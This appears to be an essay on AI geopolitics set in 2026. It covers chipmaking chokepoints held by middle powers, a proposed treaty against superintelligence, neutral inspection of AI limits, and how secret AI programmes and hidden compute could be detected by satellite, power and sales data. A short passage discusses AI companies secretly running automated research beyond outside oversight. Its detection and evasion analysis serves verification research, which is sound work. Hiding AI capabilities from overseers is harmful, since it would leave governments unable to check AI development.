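| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Within weeks or months | 2 to 4 years |
| Chipmaking materials | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others (Japan) | Within months | 1 to 5 years, depending on the material |

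ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind. It sold 44 in 2024, and the Dutch government decides which exports to license. ASML took about two decades to turn early research into machines fit for mass production. China completed a prototype in early 2025, but the machine produced no working chips that year.

A Dutch embargo on the United States would have little effect on the supply of American AI chips, because most of them are made in Taiwan. To hurt Nvidia, the Netherlands would have to cut off TSMC, and ASML would then lose one of its biggest customers. ASML's sales in 2025 were about €33 billion, equal to nearly 3% of Dutch output.

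Taiwan could do far more damage immediately. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, so a replacement factory took more than four years even with the company's full cooperation. But customers in North America provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan needs American weapons to defend itself against China. In September 2025, Taiwan tried this kind of pressure on a less important partner, South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa but suspended the measure two days later.

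South Korea's position is weaker. SK Hynix and Samsung make roughly four-fifths of the fast memory used with AI chips, but the third large producer, Micron, is American. Micron couldn't quickly replace their supply while memory is scarce, though it could build more factories. South Korea also relies on chips for about a quarter of its exports and on American troops to help defend it.

Japanese companies make about 90% of the most advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. It spoils within months, so chipmakers can't store enough for a long embargo. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on photoresist and two other materials it sold to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running because companies found other suppliers and the government paid to develop new ones. South Korean imports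 of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for cleaning and etching, fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Japan eased the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean government offered to pay the compensation from a domestic fund. The controls probably did little to bring about that offer, which came nearly four years after they began, and Japanese suppliers lost customers because of them.

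### American parts in foreign products

Washington can block many of these exports itself. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013, and TSMC and the Korean memory makers rely on American equipment. The foreign direct product rule requires an American licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology. The United States used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and in December 2024 to restrict sales of Korean memory to China. Another rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of American parts. In October 2023, Washington lowered that share to zero for some lithography machines.

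These powers weaken one of the threats Forethought suggests, which is to supply China if the United States withholds its models. Washington could forbid the sale. Export rules can't force ASML to sell to an American company, but the American government could withhold the light sources, and ASML then couldn't finish an EUV machine for anyone. Both sides need these machines, so each would harm itself by cutting off the other.

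So far, the states that control chokepoints have mostly worked with Washington. Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance. Brookings concludes that working with Washington remains the default when middle powers have built no framework of their own. France initially opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, which Brookings sees as a sign of how divided Europe is. Even the Netherlands, whose chokepoint is the hardest to replace, stresses in its international AI strategy that it must depend less on others, according to NL Digital Government.

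### How long the leverage lasts

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy favour chokepoints in almost every future and consider them most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. Amadori and colleagues doubt this leverage would last, because the leading powers could replace foreign suppliers within years.

Both views can be right, since they concern different demands. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mainly want to secure access to American models. The United States would give up little by agreeing, so even a few months of chip shortages would hurt it more. Amadori and colleagues want the leading powers to give up superintelligence, and a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept years of shortages.

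A chokepoint's value also depends on when superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence is four years away, a chokepoint that takes six years to replace gives its holder leverage until then. If it is fifteen years away, the leading power has time to build its own factories. Threats speed up that work, as Japan found in 2019. A chokepoint is therefore probably more useful as an unspoken reason not to cut off an ally than as an open threat.

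A state without a chokepoint can't create one quickly. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes Vietnam's plan to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. Even if the plan succeeds, other countries will still supply buyers with 92% of these services.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers use their combined economic weight to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. They think this would serve most middle powers better than the Vassal's Wager.

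The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could show that they were willing to join without provoking a leading power or sacrificing much. The output threshold is easier to meet, since the EU alone produces more than a sixth of the world total. But the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have only about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. Adding India would be enough to meet the population threshold. Without India, the group would need several very large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

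Members would accept a separate system of inspections and limits on dangerous AI research, perhaps the one that MIRI has drafted. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and stop buying some AI services from them. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the sale of certain chemicals to countries outside it. If a country pursued more and more dangerous research, the members would respond in steps:

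1. tighter export controls
2. sanctions on particular targets
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation.

In extreme cases, members could claim self-defence, arguing that the research was as threatening as an imminent armed attack. The treaty would specify in advance the penalty for each kind of research. All members would act at once, making it harder for the target to punish one of them alone.

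Amadori and colleagues expect the agreement to become more attractive as it grows, because members trade freely with one another and outsiders lose markets. If one leading power joined, the other would be almost alone, so each might prefer to join early rather than be the last one outside.

This would badly hurt the first members. Restricting American AI services would do them much of the same harm that the United States did to them in June 2026, and they could expect retaliation as well. Japan and South Korea would be confronting the country that defends them. A state that thought superintelligence was decades away, or likely to be safe, would see little reason to take part.

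The penalties may also be too small. Suppose that isolation would cost a leading power 5% of its output, and that its government saw a 20% chance of superintelligence doubling that output. The expected gain is 20% of output, four times the loss. Amadori and colleagues accept that even complete isolation might fail once a leading power believes superintelligence is within reach, so they want governments to act early. But few governments see enough danger at that stage to justify the cost.

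The right of self-defence is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter recognises this right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model falls far short of one. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the treaty is meant to prevent. Members would also need to know what was happening inside foreign laboratories, which is also a problem for deterrence by sabotage.

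### The September 2026 call

In September 2026, a group of leaders tried persuasion. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's, Mark Carney, to propose a joint plan on AI, and that Carney agreed within ten minutes. Carney had also been discussing the subject with President Macron and has proposed a global "technology stability" body.

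The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carried the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries, and of von der Leyen for the European Commission. A day later the number of countries had reached 21, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement makes three requests:

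- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

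The leaders did not ask for a pause, set a deadline or threaten any penalty. They also did not say who would make the tests mandatory. The EU could require them for models sold in its market, where it already has binding rules for frontier developers. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

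The signatories range from Germany, Australia and Singapore to Kenya, Kazakhstan and the UAE. Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Of the four countries whose companies dominate the steps in the table, only the Netherlands was among the first 20 to sign. Those 20 countries account for about 15% of the world's output and 6% of its people. Even if they had all signed the treaty against superintelligence instead, it would not have taken effect.

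Washington had opposed global governance of AI for months. In February, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes a slightly softer position in June, when the administration saw possible benefits in working with partners on some issues. Before a G20 technology meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

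The call didn't change this. A week later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. For now, this position requires little of Beijing, because limits on the most capable models would restrain American companies first, and not opposing oversight doesn't commit China to letting anyone into its data centres.

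The Trump administration did accept independent evaluation, an idea that also appears in the call, but on its own terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met with Trump and then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that includes independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation.

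### Smaller states as neutral inspectors

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would readily accept the other's engineers in its data centres. Inspectors from a third country could visit both and report only whether each was within the limits. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that advanced AI will remain hard to see into, which gives power to whoever runs the audits and certification. Technically capable middle powers could gain influence by doing this work when the leading powers can't check each other.

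Even imperfect inspectors could give a state enough confidence to hold back. In the trust dilemma set out earlier, a state should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose it is 60% sure, and that inspectors correctly clear an honest rival 95% of the time. If they catch half of all cheating, a clean report raises the state's confidence to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.20), or 74%, and it can hold back. If they catch only 20%, its confidence rises to just 64%, and it should still race. Inspectors would need to catch about 29% of cheating for a clean report to raise its confidence to two-thirds. If the state were only 30% sure before the inspection, they would need to catch about 80%.

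Britain seems well placed to provide them. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested leading American models before release, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement while Britain chairs the G20. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and argues that Britain should help them do so. In November, Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI security, international governance and other subjects, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

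But British testers depend on American permission. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the American government had tested them. A senior official explained, "Because they're American companies." The institute has since regained some access, but testers can't reassure one side if the other can cut off their access at any time.

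China might not regard Britain as neutral, because British and American intelligence agencies work together so closely. Singapore has a better claim to neutrality. It brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* cites this as an example of what middle powers can contribute. The foundation and a partner plan to give about $10 million for work on such roles, including neutral verification. That could pay for research on inspection methods, but not for a permanent inspectorate.

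Smaller states made a similar offer during the Cold War. In 1986, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the year before, but the United States kept testing and didn't accept the offer. The United States didn't want to stop, and help with monitoring couldn't change that.

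In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on global safeguards but needs both the United States and China on board. In *Breaking the deadlock*, Wilkinson (2026) considers coordination nearly impossible at present because both countries put national advantage first, and advises governments to prepare for a crisis that might persuade the two countries to cooperate. Training inspectors and testing their methods beforehand would help, since doing so after an accident would take too long.

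A government's other policies can also make it less acceptable as an inspector. China is unlikely to accept Dutch inspectors while the Netherlands refuses to sell it EUV machines, and neither leading power would want to open its laboratories to countries building their own frontier models.

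## Secret AI programmes

Four things about an AI programme can be secret, and a government or company may hide some of them while making others public:

- *Its existence.* For most of 2025, hardly anyone outside a laboratory in Shenzhen knew that China had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine.
- *Its scale.* Chinese companies openly train large models, but smuggling makes it hard to say how much compute they have.
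- *Its results.* A company can show off a new data centre and tell nobody what the model it trained there can do.
- *A partner's help.* France secretly helped Israel build its reactor at Dimona. Two states could share a model or a training method just as quietly.

### Why a race rewards secrecy

Fear of sabotage is one reason to hide a project. Delaney points out that if the American government expected China to attack American AI projects, its best strategy might be to avoid racing visibly. A threat meant to stop a race could therefore just make it secret. Some Americans have also proposed attacks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues for a heavily protected American project that would also disrupt its rivals.

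Export controls also encourage secrecy, because a buyer with forbidden chips won't advertise them. Developers also have reason to hide their work because they worry about copying. In April 2026, the White House accused China of copying American AI on an industrial scale and promised to warn American companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a determined state could spend years hacking a project, recruiting its staff and tampering with its hardware. A smaller state may also want to hide a project from its own protector, as Israel did with its nuclear programme.

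RAND researchers find that research ideas leak mainly through people, so keeping the ideas secret means dividing staff into groups that can't talk freely, which makes the work less efficient.

Secrecy also feeds the race, because rivals who can't see a programme tend to assume the worst. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs helped to show in 1961 that it had no more than about 25 launchers, but by then the United States had begun a large missile build-up. Delaney expects the same pressure even after an agreement to slow down AI, because if neither side can check on the other, each has a reason to cheat first.

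### How outsiders find a large project

Large AI projects use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the cooling equipment makes big data centres easy to spot from space.

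Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe what makes such a site unusual. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres but must shed 10 megawatts of heat, usually with cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. An image classifier that they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Satellites can also detect the heat itself. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, says that its images show activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres (DataCentreNews UK).

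Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s with cooling use about as much power as 20 American households, around the clock. Utilities already find loads of this size. BC Hydro, a power company in British Columbia, compared readings from different points on its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Each site used roughly as much power as 16 H100s, and BC Hydro cut the theft by over 80%.

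Sales records help to trace the chips. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments also publish useful evidence. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* shows, from thousands of the Chinese military's purchasing documents, that it was acquiring advanced American chips.

People can also reveal a secret programme. A large project has to hire specialists, who may stop publishing or move to an unexpected city, and any of them might tell others about the work. Scher and Thiergart consider spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the methods that inspectors could use within a year.

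None of these signs is conclusive. A constant load of 10 megawatts could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, so investigators have to combine several kinds of evidence.

### How much could stay hidden

A full national AI effort would be too large to hide. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the United States could gather the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips. They would need 35 gigawatts at the H100's power use, more than the total for all the AI data centres in Stanford HAI's worldwide count.

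For smaller projects, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is hiding its sites, outsiders can't rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000. The lower figure rests on a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Sales records suggest a rough upper limit of about a million chips, the number unaccounted for worldwide.

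Parshall calculates how many random inspections a country would need to find a secret training run on its own territory. For a two-year run using about 2,000 H100s spread across some 130 small sites, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site before the run ended. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise the equipment and can trust the electricity data, so it applies to private projects that a government wants to find, not to a government hiding its own.

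*Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly control AI, considers a secret Chinese government project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, which quotes the group, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without leaving clear evidence if it began preparing a year before the agreement. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, about 130 times what Europe's EFAI laboratory expects to have.

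The decade depends on an agreement that also slows everyone else down. In an open race, a hidden project falls behind much faster. Parshall cites a formula from Epoch AI for the longest training run worth starting, in years:

longest run = 1 / (growth in computing power per dollar + growth in the efficiency of algorithms + growth in spending).

At present, these three multiply by about 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year. The formula divides one year by the sum of their natural logarithms, 2.67, which gives a longest worthwhile run of about four and a half months. A developer that takes longer will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. A state that hid a fixed stock of chips for several years might therefore lose the race even if the programme stayed secret.

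### China's secret lithography project

The best-documented secret programme in the AI race is China's effort to build its own chipmaking machines. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in Shenzhen. The engineers worked under aliases, and one was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across the country, and keeps its own teams apart so that few people know the whole plan.

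The Chinese government was open about wanting to make its own chips, but it kept its prototype EUV lithography machine secret for most of a year. The prototype was working in early 2025, and Reuters reported it that December. There were signs before then. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML staff since at least 2020, a Chinese institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and a team under a former ASML scientist filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. These signs showed that China was pursuing the technology, but not how far it had got. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

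Reuters relied largely on two unnamed people, and Chinese authorities didn't respond to its questions. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype can produce extreme ultraviolet light but had still made no working chips by August 2026. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In October, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) still described China as far behind ASML.

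China also surprised outsiders with an older type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In June 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) predicted that China would produce the advanced "immersion" version on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Five weeks later, news broke that a state-backed company in Shanghai, which the sources wouldn't name, had begun mass production, with the first deliveries due this year (*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026)). But James puts production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, so the forecast could still be right about commercial scale.

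A project to build chipmaking machines is easier to hide than a large training run because it depends more on skilled people and unusual parts than on vast amounts of electricity. The Netherlands may therefore get little warning before its control over the supply of these machines weakens.

### Smuggled chips

Prosecutions also reveal some of what states and companies hide. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips.

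These cases cover only a small part of the trade. $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, less than 1% of the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling into China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also finds that large volumes probably reach China, and that existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data. Given this uncertainty, rivals could assume the worst about how much compute China has.

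### What American companies don't release

American AI companies can keep what their models do secret, even though they can't hide their data centres. The public knows that Anthropic restricted Mythos and that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only because the companies chose to say so. A smaller state that compares its own AI with the best model on sale may therefore underestimate how far behind it is.

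*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company whose AI had begun to automate research might keep its progress secret, partly for fear of a government takeover. If a few months of automated research could produce an extremely powerful model, outsiders might not notice in time. One objection is that developers may need customer feedback to train powerful models, which would force them to release something.

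On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies describe these as flaws in the underlying mathematics that "have always existed" (Anthropic, 2026). They do not consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards don't share them. Both companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

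OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the cryptography flaws first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged a faster move to the new standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) connects that warning to the companies' findings. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm the markets.

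Britain learned enough to judge the threat for itself because it was a close US ally, not because it had built a frontier model. A government that wasn't briefed could only follow the public advice, without knowing which of its systems were weak. Until a country switches to the new standards, anyone who knows the flaws, including its allies, might be able to use them against it.

### What silence says about smaller states

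None of these cases involves a smaller state secretly building frontier AI, alone or with partners. This is evidence against such projects, but its strength depends on their size. The table assumes an initial 10% chance that a given state is running a secret project. For projects of different sizes, it shows how far a lack of news should lower that chance, and how long the project would take to repeat the training of xAI's Grok 4, estimated earlier at 240 million GPU-hours.

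| Hidden H100s | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Assumed chance that the public would have heard | Chance of a hidden project, given no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 days | 95% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years | 70% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 27 years | 20% | 8% |
| 100 | 270 years | 2% | 10% |

These chances of staying hidden are invented, but they fall as projects get bigger, as Koopmanschap and Barten's findings suggest they should. A lack of reports is therefore good evidence that no secret project is big enough to compete at the frontier. By Abecassis and colleagues' count, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be bigger than all the known clusters of the other G7 countries combined.

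A lack of public reports is very weak evidence that a state has no small secret project. With 1,000 H100 chips, a state could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, or adapt a newer open-weight model for spying or hacking. That might be all the state wanted, though it wouldn't keep it level with the leading powers.

The public may also not hear of a secret programme because those who know about it stay quiet. An intelligence agency that discovers an ally's project may prefer to pressure the ally in private. Help from a partner is even harder to detect, since sharing a model or training method requires no new data centre. The public did not learn of the secret American help for France's nuclear programme until 1989, two decades after it began.
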